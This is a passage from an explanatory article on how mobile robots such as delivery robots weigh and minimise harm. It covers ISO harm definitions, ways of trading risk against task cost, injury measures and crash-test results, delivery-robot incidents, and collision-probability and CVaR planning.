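# Minimising harm to people and property when mobile robots are deployed

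## What it means for a mobile robot to minimise harm

A mobile robot is a machine that moves through its surroundings under the control of its own computer, unlike a factory arm, which works from one fixed spot. Examples include wheeled delivery carts, warehouse vehicles, robot vacuum cleaners, four-legged inspection robots, humanoids and drones. Driverless cars are also mobile robots, though much heavier and faster than the rest, and much of the best evidence on safety comes from them. Hospitals and warehouses have used mobile robots for years, mostly among staff, but the robots are now being used among the general public too. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) report that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have run in private homes, and name Tesla, Figure and 1X among the companies building robots for the places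 where people live and work.

Many of the people near a mobile robot are bystanders who neither operate it nor benefit from it, and usually nobody asked them whether they wanted it there. To make the robot do them as little harm as possible, engineers have to supply a measure of harm, a rule for weighing harm against the robot's task, and a mechanism that enforces the rule while the robot moves.

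A small delivery robot is a convenient example. It weighs 60 kg, about as much as a light adult, and travels at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. It carries groceries from a depot to people's doors and shares the pavement with pedestrians, prams, dogs and parked bicycles.

A mobile robot repeats the same steps in a loop. Cameras and range sensors detect its surroundings, and software turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction step estimates where the moving objects could be over the next few seconds. A planner then selects a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into motor and brake commands. By then the surroundings have changed a little, and the loop starts again. If each pass takes a tenth of a second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 15 cm per pass. Some newer robots merge several of these steps into a learned policy, a controller whose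 behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, describe models that go almost directly from observations and an instruction to actions.

Whatever its design, a robot's software works only with an estimate of harm. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog and must not spill it on either. The rule in the software may leave out the dog, the observation behind the decision may be out of date, or the robot may move differently than predicted. Passing a safety check therefore shows only that the action met the requirement as the software represented it, given the evidence available at the time.

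### Harm, hazard and risk

The vocabulary comes from machine design, where the basic standard is ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (International Organization for Standardization, 2010). It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, give a hot surface, a sharp edge and a heavy load as examples of hazards. For the delivery robot, the main hazard is its own mass in motion. This hazard is present even when the robot circles an empty yard at night, but a hazardous situation arises only when someone is exposed to it, such as a pedestrian who steps out of a doorway in front of the robot. If the brakes then respond late, the pedestrian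 may suffer harm, such as a bruise or a broken hip.

Severity is how bad a harm is, and medical injury scales grade it. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. In *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, usually known as Guide 51, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) explain that this probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. The designer of the delivery robot can work on each of these. A route that avoids the school gate at three o'clock reduces exposure, better brakes make the hazardous event rarer, and an audible warning gives a pedestrian time to step aside. A soft bumper lowers the severity of the harm but not the probability of a collision.

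Safety, as these standards define it, allows for some risk. ISO/IEC (1990) defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 edition of Guide 51 defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and treats acceptable and tolerable as synonyms. Obi and colleagues take the same idea from ISO 12100, where the corresponding term is adequate risk reduction. Guide 51 advises against using "safe" as an adjective, because people tend to hear a promise of no risk at all, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Some risk remains after every protective measure. How much of it is tolerable depends, by the guide's definition, on the current values of society, so engineers cannot decide this on their own.

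ISO 12100 excludes damage to domestic animals, property and the environment from its scope, so a delivery robot that runs over a cat or cracks a glass door has done no "harm" in the standard's sense. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the exclusion but adds a note that the same risk assessment method can work equally well for such damage. The revision was still a draft in July 2026, with the public enquiry due to end on 14 September, according to the German standards body's listing, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

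Other documents from the same organisations define harm differently. Guide 51 includes damage to property or the environment. ISO 13482, the standard for personal-care robots, covers domestic animals and property where relevant, as Tsai and colleagues note. The wider definition is clearly right for a robot on a public pavement, but it helps to keep property damage separate from injury. A planner that adds a scratched car and a broken wrist into a single total implicitly weights one against the other, and someone should choose that weighting deliberately.

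### Three ways to put harm into the objective

If a programmer tells a delivery robot only to minimise harm, its best plan is to stay in the depot, where it will run into nobody but also deliver no groceries. The objective must therefore include the delivery task too, and the difficulty is how to combine the two goals.

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, the planner has four options for one delivery, and a delivery that never happens counts the same as one that takes an hour.

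| Plan | Time | Chance of injuring somebody, per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the crowded square | 8 minutes | 4 |
| Take the side street | 10 minutes | 1 |
| Go the long way round | 14 minutes | 0.5 |
| Stay in the depot | counts as 60 minutes | 0 |

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set three common answers side by side. Write x for the plan, C for what the plan costs in terms of the task (here, time) and R for its risk:

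- Cost: minimise C(x) + λR(x).
- Limit: minimise C(x), subject to R(x) ≤ δ.
- Ranking: minimise R(x) first, and use C(x) only to break ties.

In the cost form, λ is the number of minutes of delay the designer will accept to remove a one-in-a-million chance of injury. With λ below about 0.67, the planner sends the robot across the square. Between 0.67 and 8 it selects the side street, between 8 and 92 the long way round, and above 92 the depot. λ is hard to set well. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes such weights as highly dependent on the scenario and prone to misinterpretation.

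Penalising a robot for collisions does not rule them out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a learning system that loses 100 points for a collision. The system may still collide if the expected reward elsewhere outweighs the penalty, if the penalty is on the wrong scale, or if its estimates are wrong when it extrapolates.

A limit separates what the designer wants from what must not happen. With δ at 1 per million, the planner selects the side street, however urgent the groceries are. But setting a limit is similar to weighting harm in the objective. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that solving the problem with a limit also produces a λ, which acts as the penalty for exceeding the limit. A training algorithm can raise this penalty while the robot is over the limit and lower it when the robot is below it. In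 the example, a limit of 1 per million has the same effect as any λ between 0.67 and 8, so a designer who sets a limit to avoid assigning a weight to injury has more or less assigned one anyway.

A risk limit does not always correspond to a value of λ. If we add a fifth plan that takes 13 minutes at a risk of 0.9, a limit of 0.95 selects it, but no value of λ does. This is a known limitation of weighted sums, which Halder and colleagues also list.

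The limit can also allow individual trips that exceed it. In the constrained Markov decision process, the form common in machine learning, the limit applies to an average over many runs. If the limit is 2 per million, the fastest policy that meets it is to cross the square on one trip in three and take the side street on the others. The average risk is then exactly 2 per million and the average time drops from 10 minutes to 9 minutes 20 seconds, but each trip across the square still carries a risk of 4 per million. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy under such a constraint may have to randomise in this way.

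Under this ranking, no gain in speed or anything else can make up for even the smallest increase in risk. Mathematicians call such an ordering lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. Shakerinava and colleagues liken it to Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which not injuring a human being comes before everything else. In general, no single score can reproduce such an ordering, so no value of λ will do so in every situation. For the delivery robot, staying in the depot would rank first. Even if that option were removed, a two-hour detour at a risk of 0.499 would rank above the long way round at 0.5.

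Ties make a ranking usable. Halder and colleagues show a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision is the top rule, with progress and lane-keeping below it. Several paths avoid a collision, so they tie on the top rule and the choice depends on the lower rules. The chosen path leaves the lane, passes the vehicle and returns. For the delivery robot, a designer could treat all risks up to 2 per million as equal, and the side street would again be chosen, as it is under a limit.

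A strict limit and the ranking differ when every available plan breaks the limit, for example because a crowd has closed in around the robot. Under a strict limit, the planner then has no acceptable plan, but with the ranking it can still choose the least harmful one. That seems the best reason to use a ranking, at least for the worst injuries. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that truly cannot be traded off may be less common in practice.

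A deployed robot can be so cautious that it gets little done, much like one kept in the depot. In what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, a planner rates every path ahead as unsafe and the robot stops where it is. Performance can drop well before a robot freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance fell by a factor of three at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which freezing began only at 0.55. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots built only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that working with them becomes impossible.

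A stationary robot can also cause harm. Robots usually fall back on a controlled stop when they can no longer show that their plan is safe. But Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, observe that a robot can stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. They prove that a controller is safe and also that it still allows the robot to reach its goal, a test that the robot in the depot would fail.

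### Static, dynamic and open environments

What a designer can guarantee depends on the robot's surroundings. In a static environment, only the robot moves, so Mitsch and colleagues treat every collision as the robot's fault. They can prove that no collision will happen as long as the real robot behaves like their model. In a dynamic environment, people, vehicles or objects also move, and somebody can walk into a robot that has already stopped. Designers therefore often make a weaker guarantee, called passive safety, that the robot will be at rest whenever a collision happens. An open environment adds objects and situations that nobody could list in full before deployment. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a household robot that moves a desk lamp and pulls a glass pitcher off the table without touching it, because the lamp's cord has caught on the pitcher's handle.

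Conditions on the same pavement can change within a day. It is close to static at four in the morning and dynamic at rush hour. Later, a street market may set up, and a dog's lead may hang between owner and dog across what the robot's sensors register as free space. Manufacturers narrow the problem by declaring an operating domain, which specifies the places, speeds, weather, users and tasks for which the robot is fit. They can exclude market days from that domain, but they cannot control whether people bring dogs onto the pavement on other days.

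## How injury from a robot is measured

To weigh injuries against time, a planner needs a number for how bad each injury would be. To get it, engineers measure a physical quantity in the collision, such as force or acceleration, then use data from past accidents or from volunteers to convert it into a chance of injury or a level of pain. Car testers mostly look at serious injury, whereas the limits for factory robots start where pain begins. A collision can therefore pass a car safety test and still far exceed the limits for factory robots.

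### Injury scales and the head injury criterion

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades a single injury, mainly by its threat to life. Level 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious, 4 severe, 5 critical and 6 maximal, and "AIS3+" means level 3 or worse. Car testers set limits on the chance of an injury reaching a given level. According to *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022), a car gets the top rating if the chance of an AIS3+ injury is 5%, and the European programme Euro NCAP treats a 20% chance as unacceptable.

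A dummy has no bones to break, so testers fit it with sensors and convert the readings into probabilities, using curves based on past injuries. For the head, the usual measure is the head injury criterion (HIC):

HIC = max over t₁, t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5

Here a(t) is the head's acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the interval in seconds. The term in square brackets is the average acceleration over the interval, and the HIC is the highest score for any interval. A common version, HIC15, allows intervals of up to 15 milliseconds.

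Because of the exponent, a short, hard jolt produces a far higher HIC than a longer, gentler one, even if both leave the head moving at the same speed. Suppose a robot sets a stationary head moving at 3 m/s. If the head accelerates steadily over 10 milliseconds, its acceleration is about 31 g and the HIC is about 52. Over 2 milliseconds, the acceleration is about 153 g and the HIC is about 580. Paez-Granados and Billard give 500 as the car industry's cut-off, corresponding to a 5% chance of serious injury. HIC doesn't account for rotation, though, and they warn that an impact that also twists the head could cause severe brain injury.

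### Force and pressure limits for factory robots

The best-known limits for robots come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that ISO has since moved the limits unchanged into an annex of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025. The limits are much stricter than those for cars. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) explains that unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and that the specification permits no injury, even a slight one.

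The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small plunger against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, describes searches of literature and databases for injury data, and Behrens and colleagues call the resulting limits preliminary.

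To replace them, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. For impacts, they swung a padded or hard-faced pendulum at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up before the blow. Physicians ruled out any test on the neck muscle because a blow there might affect vital nerves. They found that men and women have different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so a single limit does not protect both equally.

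For most of the body, the specification allows at least twice as much force in a contact shorter than half a second as in a sustained one. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* supports that factor, putting the typical pain threshold for impacts at about twice that for pinching. However, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that volunteers began to feel pain below the specification's limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them. Very few had even minor bruises afterwards. The limits are therefore an unreliable guide to when pain starts, but for healthy adults they seem to leave some margin before injury.

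Injury depends on pressure (force divided by contact area) as well as force, since the same push hurts more through a corner than through a flat panel. Zanella and colleagues note that the listed forces typically assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm². If the real area is 2 cm², the same pressure limit permits twice the force and, in the model below, twice the speed.

All these limits were made for adults at work. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes a standard for industrial robots and the staff around them. A measurement method from ISO (2023) also covers service robots in professional use, but not consumer robots. A draft ISO technical report on contact with moving machinery focuses on adults and excludes contact above the shoulders and injuries from falls. Robots on pavements move among small children whose heads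 are level with the bumper, and older people who fall easily.

### A spring model of the collision

Engineers use a simple model with two masses and a spring to turn a force limit into a speed limit. The robot, of mass m_R, moves at speed v towards a stationary body part of effective mass m_H, and a spring of stiffness k represents the tissue between them. Effective mass is the mass that takes part in the collision, including whatever the struck part drags along. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a forearm, which weighs about 1.4 kg but has an effective mass of 2 kg. A standing person's thigh has an effective mass of 75 kg, the mass of the whole body, because it cannot recoil.

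1. Before contact, the kinetic energy is ½m_R v².
2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this common speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).
3. The kinetic energy has then dropped by E = ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass.
4. That energy is now in the spring, which stores F²/(2k) at force F. Setting the two equal gives F = v√(μk).

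The peak force comes at the moment of greatest compression, so it makes no difference whether the robot then bounces off or keeps pushing.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for each part of the body. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for the 60 kg delivery robot at 1.5 m/s, with a rigid front.

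| Body region | Limit, sustained contact (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Peak force from the robot (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 1,176 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 1,162 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 317 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 1,936 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 60 | 75 | 2,121 |

At the lower leg, where a low robot is most likely to hit an adult, the force is about eight times the 260 N allowed for a brief contact. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to slow to 0.18 m/s and would take an hour and a half to travel a kilometre. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the same formula to a brief blow to the hand and gets similarly low top speeds of 0.26 and 0.32 m/s for two common factory robot arms. A delivery robot that keeps to a walking pace therefore has to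 meet its safety target mainly by avoiding collisions with people.

The formula also shows that a robot's weight affects the peak force less than its speed does. The reduced mass is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, so once the robot is much heavier than the body part it hits, extra weight adds little force. At 1.5 m/s, a 20 kg robot hits an adult's head with 1,103 N and a 133 kg robot with 1,199 N, and the force would not exceed 1,219 N however heavy the robot was. Halving the delivery robot's weight would cut the peak force by about 3% at the head and 20% at the lower leg, while halving its speed would cut the force by 50% everywhere.

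A designer can also reduce stiffness by adding a soft bumper, which acts as a second spring in line with the tissue. With a bumper of 20 N/mm against a lower leg of 60 N/mm, the combined stiffness is 15 N/mm, a quarter of the leg's alone, and the peak force halves. The bumper has to compress by about 5 cm to do this, so a thin layer of foam would not be enough.

Weight matters much more when a person cannot move away. If the robot pins somebody's leg against a wall, the leg's effective mass is practically infinite, so μ equals the robot's mass and the force keeps growing with the square root of that mass. A 133 kg robot then hits with about 50% more force than a 60 kg one. Zanella and colleagues point out that the speed formula in ISO/TS 15066 does not explicitly cover this case. They also note that a heavy robot keeps much of its energy after the first impact and can then push the person.

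Behrens and colleagues describe soft tissue as viscous and increasingly stiff under load, unlike a simple spring, but say that other researchers have found the model's estimates of peak force good. For robot arms, mass is another source of error because the effective mass changes with posture. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) calls the specification's shortcut for estimating effective mass simplified and inaccurate.

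### Crash tests with a child and an adult dummy

Paez-Granados and Billard measured such collisions at a car-crash facility in Biel, Switzerland. A rail system drove Qolo, a powered device that carries people who cannot use their legs, into a dummy at constant speed. Qolo hit the dummy with a rounded nylon plate that had a force sensor behind it. The device weighed 60 kg empty, like the delivery robot, and 133 kg with an adult dummy on board, similar to a powered wheelchair and its user.

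One pedestrian dummy represented a child aged 3 to 5, about 1 m tall and weighing 15 kg. The other represented a man of average size for the US, 1.8 m tall and weighing 81.5 kg. The child dummy took 14 impacts to the head, chest or lower legs, and the adult dummy took five to the lower legs. The main test speeds were 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The highest is quite realistic, because a robot moving at 1.5 m/s and an adult walking towards it at 1.6 m/s approach each other at that speed.

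| Speed at impact | Child's head (133 kg robot) | Child's chest, chance of AIS3+ | Adult's tibia (133 kg robot), chance of fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | HIC15 of 10 | not significant | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | HIC15 of 44 | not significant | 14.9% |
| 3.1 m/s | HIC15 of 549, 14% chance of AIS3+ | 32.4% (60 kg), 50.8% (133 kg) | 33.2% |

At 3.1 m/s, the tension in the child dummy's neck also reached 1.44 kN, for an estimated 20% chance of serious neck injury.

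When the speed roughly doubles, from 1.5 to 3.1 m/s, the head injury criterion (HIC) rises more than twelvefold. If the contact behaved like a linear spring, the HIC would rise only about sixfold, so the real contact seems to stiffen as it compresses. Paez-Granados and Billard conclude that keeping the closing speed below 1.5 m/s holds the risk of serious injury under 5%. That figure excludes a broken tibia (shinbone), which they class as a moderate injury and which already had a probability of 7.7% at 1.0 m/s. They add that the risk of fracture is 1.68 times as high for women under 40 as for men of that age, and higher still for women over 70.

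The results on weight partly agree with the spring model. The 60 kg and 133 kg robots hit the child's chest with almost the same peak force, 1.26 and 1.27 kN. But the heavier robot pushed the chest in further, 27.6 mm compared with 23.4 mm, and the estimated risk rose from about a third to a half. The size of the difference is uncertain because each weight had only one or two high-speed trials, at slightly different speeds. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that extra weight is harmless once the peak force has levelled off.

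Paez-Granados and Billard fitted a computer model to the head impacts and then varied the robot's mass and surface material in simulation. Above 20 kg, the robot's mass made little difference to the risk to the child's head, but below 10 kg the risk dropped considerably. Replacing nylon with a rubber such as EPDM, which is used in playground surfaces, cut peak acceleration by up to 82% and HIC by up to 93%. A softer plastic reduced injury by 29%, and carbon fibre increased it by 15%. The researchers did not crash-test soft covers and validated the model only with nylon, where its HIC was off by 32% at the lowest speed and about 6% at the other two. Softer surfaces very plausibly reduce injury, but a manufacturer would need to test the actual bumper.

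The injury probabilities are also less precise than their decimal places imply. Injury data for children are scarce, so Paez-Granados and Billard rescaled injury curves from adults. They tested dummies of one child size and one adult male size, could not obtain a female dummy with the necessary sensors, and ran most combinations of speed and body part only once. They also used a single wheeled device, and the probabilities do not apply to a humanoid, which could fall onto someone.

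### When the fall does the damage

After the impact, the dummies usually fell onto concrete. In 7 of the 14 trials with the child dummy, the fall alone gave a better-than-even chance of a serious head injury. The same was true in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell; in the other two, the mechanism that should have released it failed. Paez-Granados and Billard also give overall figures of 70% of cases at low speed and 66% at high speed, which are hard to reconcile with those counts. By either measure, driving slowly did not make the fall safe. In 18% of cases, the dummy folded and landed on its shoulders first, which prevented head injury at any speed.

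A head that drops 1 m hits the ground at about 4.4 m/s, faster than the robot moved in any of these tests, and concrete is very stiff. The robot's speed affects whether the person falls, but has little influence on how hard the head lands. Tests with a dummy cannot measure how likely a fall is, because a dummy has no reflexes. A healthy young adult may take a step and recover from a bump that would knock over an 80-year-old, and a person who sees the robot coming is more likely to stay upright.

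FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (July 2026) reported that a parking attendant at Arizona State University was suing Starship Technologies, which makes six-wheeled delivery robots. She alleges that in September 2023, when she was 73, one of the robots passed her, reversed without warning as she walked behind it, hit her lower leg and knocked her down. Her lawyers say she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

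The university police report by Van Buhler (2023) supports part of this account. Security video showed the robot reversing into the woman and knocking her over. The robot then drove a few feet away and reversed towards her again. One of the report's two narratives appears to describe a second strike, but in the other the robot stopped short of her. The officer recorded lower back pain and a cut about four inches long near her elbow, but no fracture, and she declined an ambulance. If her allegations are correct, the robot touched her leg but the worst injury was to her spine, which a force limit for the lower leg would not have captured.

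People can be hurt even when the contact force between them and the robot is zero. In October 2026 a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. Standing passengers fell, and the transport company counted up to nine injured, according to The Machine Record's database entry *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Wilkins (2026) also reports nine injured in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*.

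### A margin that a controller can track

For direct contact, an injury limit becomes useful to a robot's software once it is a number that the software can compute while the robot moves. Pagliarani and colleagues propose the margin

ρ(t) = 1 − F(t) / F_max

where F(t) is the total contact force at time t and F_max is the force allowed for that person and situation. A positive ρ means that the force is within the limit, zero means that it is exactly at the limit, and a negative ρ means that the robot has exceeded it. For a brief contact with an adult's lower leg, with F_max at 260 N, the delivery robot's predicted peak force gives a margin of about 0.18 at 0.15 m/s and about −7.2 at 1.5 m/s. The same form works for pressure, compression, energy or acceleration, so a designer can track several limits on one scale.

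The margin must be predicted to be useful before a collision, and the prediction can be wrong. The camera may miss a child behind a parked car, or a person may step sideways. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore suggest using a pessimistic estimate. For each possible action, the software estimates a lower bound on the smallest margin that will occur. The bound is set so that the real value falls below it in at most a chosen share of validation trials, say 5%. The robot takes an action only if this bound is positive, and otherwise switches to its fallback.

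Even a correct force can give a misleading margin if F_max is wrong. The limit for sustained contact is 140 N for the hand but 65 N for the face, so a robot that applies the hand limit but touches a face may compute a comfortable margin while exceeding the real limit. For a child or a frail adult, the industrial values may be too high for every part of the body.

The total force F also doesn't account for contact area, so a sharp edge and a flat panel can have the same margin. And because F is the size of a vector sum, forces from opposite sides cancel out. If two parts of a robot squeeze a wrist with 300 N each, the sum is close to zero and ρ is close to 1. Pagliarani and colleagues restrict their formula to blunt impact and sustained contact, and require additional criteria for clamping, sharp contact, heat, electricity and chemicals. Falls also need their own criterion, because a push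 well within the force limit can still make an unsteady person lose their balance.

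## Turning harm into a quantity a planner can minimise

A force limit applies once the robot is touching somebody. Before contact, the planner has to compare paths on which a collision may or may not happen, so it needs the probability and severity of each possible collision. Multiplying the two for each collision and adding up the results gives the path's expected harm. Somebody has to decide which harms to include and whose to count.

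### From predicted motion to a chance of collision

Because a pedestrian may turn or stop, prediction software often outputs a probability distribution over positions for each future moment instead of a single path. A common choice is the Gaussian, which peaks at the most likely position and usually gets wider for later moments. A weighted mixture of Gaussians can represent a pedestrian who might either continue straight or cross the road.

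If robot and pedestrian are treated as circles, they touch when their centres are closer than r, the sum of the two radii. The probability of a collision with person i at time t is then the volume under the hill within a distance r of the robot's planned position q:

P(i,t) = ∬ p(i,t)(x, y) dx dy, over all points within r of q(t)

Suppose the delivery robot and a pedestrian each have a radius of 0.3 m, and the prediction of the pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction. If the robot passes 1 m from the expected position, the chance of contact at that moment is about 1 in 8, compared with about 1 in 800 at 2 m.

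With several people nearby, the chance of hitting at least one of them is

P(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − P(i,t))

provided that the prediction errors are independent. Ten people who each pose a 1% risk together pose a risk of 9.6%. The independence is doubtful for a family walking together, who tend to turn together.

Combining the collision probabilities along a path is harder, since someone who is in the way now will probably still be there a fifth of a second later. If a path has 20 time steps with a 1% chance of collision at each, adding the steps gives 20%, treating them as independent gives 18%, and taking the largest gives 1%. If the software halves the time step and each of the 40 steps still has a 1% chance, the first two answers rise to 40% and 33%, although the path is the same. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, point out that under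 independence the answer approaches 100% for any path as the steps get finer. They consider the assumption reasonable for a stream of people or falling debris. For a fixed pillar whose position is uncertain, they instead integrate once over the whole area the robot sweeps.

The sum of the risks at successive moments along a path is an upper bound on the true probability for the whole path, and the maximum is a lower bound. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) takes the maximum because the risks at successive moments are not independent. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) weights the moments with a survival function before combining them. The choice of method matters more for claiming that a path meets a stated limit than for ranking similar paths.

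### Adding severity

Write S(i,t) for the severity of a collision with person i at time t. The expected harm of a path is then

Expected harm = Σ over t, Σ over i, of P(i,t) × S(i,t)

*Failing Gracefully* (2026) uses an objective of this kind for robots that may break down mid-task. It sums harm over the robot's parts and everything near them, multiplies the total by a weight w, and adds the cost of the motion. The sum also runs over time, so it can count one collision at several steps. The total is therefore a score for comparing paths, not a count of injuries.

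Many learned driving systems use a constant for S. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest version, a fixed penalty for any collision, and suggests including the speed at impact to reflect severity. Geisslinger and colleagues go further and estimate how abruptly the collision changes each party's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

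H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, α is the angle between their directions, and H is the probability of a serious injury (AIS3+). By the first formula, the 60 kg delivery robot at 1.5 m/s would change a standing 75 kg adult's speed by 0.67 m/s, and a 1,500 kg car at the same speed would change it by 1.43 m/s. The constants in the second formula were fitted to US road crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, so a robot maker would need new ones.

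In line with ethics committees' requirements, the model leaves out age and sex so that the planner treats everyone alike. But age and sex both affect how easily a bone breaks, so the planner will underestimate the harm to some people.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, also account for which parts of two vehicles collide. They cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and give every pair of circles its own severity, based on kinetic energy and a weighting factor. The circles enclose the whole vehicle, so the method tends to overestimate the probability of a collision. In simulated side impacts at 50 km/h, the peak risk, in the model's own units, was 121,000 for a hit on the driver's door, 107,000 near the front and 69,000 near the rear.

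Those differences depend heavily on weights that the researchers picked by hand (20, 5 and 1), so the five test cases do not show that the method predicts injuries. Severity took very little time to compute, accounting for less than 0.01 milliseconds of an estimate that took 0.26 milliseconds with two circles per vehicle and 0.43 with three.

### Limits, averages and worst cases

In the following example, with made-up numbers, a collision limit and expected harm lead to opposite choices.

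| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of serious injury per collision | 30% | 1% |
| Collisions per 100,000 trips | 10 | 100 |
| Serious injuries per 100,000 trips | 3 | 1 |

Path A might cross a road with fast cyclists, and Path B a busy square at a crawl. A chance constraint puts a ceiling on the probability of a collision:

P(collision) ≤ ε

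With the limit on collision probability, ε, set at 1 in 5,000, the planner may take Path A but not Path B. A planner that instead minimises expected serious injuries would take Path B. The constraint does not account for severity, so it would allow Path A even if every collision there caused a serious injury. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider such constraints suitable for yes-or-no events, but not for outcomes that vary in severity.

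Path B causes 99 lesser collisions per 100,000 trips, compared with 7 on Path A, so it is not obviously the right choice either. Someone has to decide how many lesser collisions are as bad as one serious injury. If the answer is fewer than 46, Path A also has the lower expected harm.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a car does not crash on average. At the other extreme, they note, a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

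CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ, where VaR_τ(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ τ}

Z is the cost of a trip, and VaR_τ is the level that the cost exceeds with probability at most τ. CVaR is the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks.

Suppose a serious injury counts as 30 points and a lesser collision as 1. Over 100,000 trips, Path A totals 97 points and Path B 129, so A has the lower average. CVaR here is the average over only the worst 1 in 10,000 trips, which is 10 trips on each path. On Path A, these include all three serious injuries and seven lesser collisions, and average 9.7 points. On Path B, they include one serious injury and nine lesser collisions, and average 3.9, so B has the lower CVaR. The Basel Committee made a similar change for banks in 2014, when it replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk.

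For a robot that learns from experience, the constrained Markov decision process mentioned earlier has this form:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(t)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward for the task, c is the safety cost, d is the limit, and γ is a factor that discounts later steps. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) trains a robot this way to choose its velocity from people's current and predicted positions. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds CVaR to the training to put more weight on the worst runs than a limit on the average does.

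### A planner that samples its way through a crowd

*Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that estimates the joint risk from everyone nearby. Every fifth of a second, it generates 400 candidate sequences of commands and simulates each for 4 seconds in 20 steps, which requires 8,000 collision probabilities. Computing them one after another, at 0.26 milliseconds each, would take about two seconds. The planner instead scatters 20,000 random points over the area that the candidates cover at each step, evaluates the risk at each point once, and reuses the results for all 400 candidates.

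Its risk cost has two parts:

C_risk = w_soft × P + w_hard × [1 if P > 0.05, otherwise 0]

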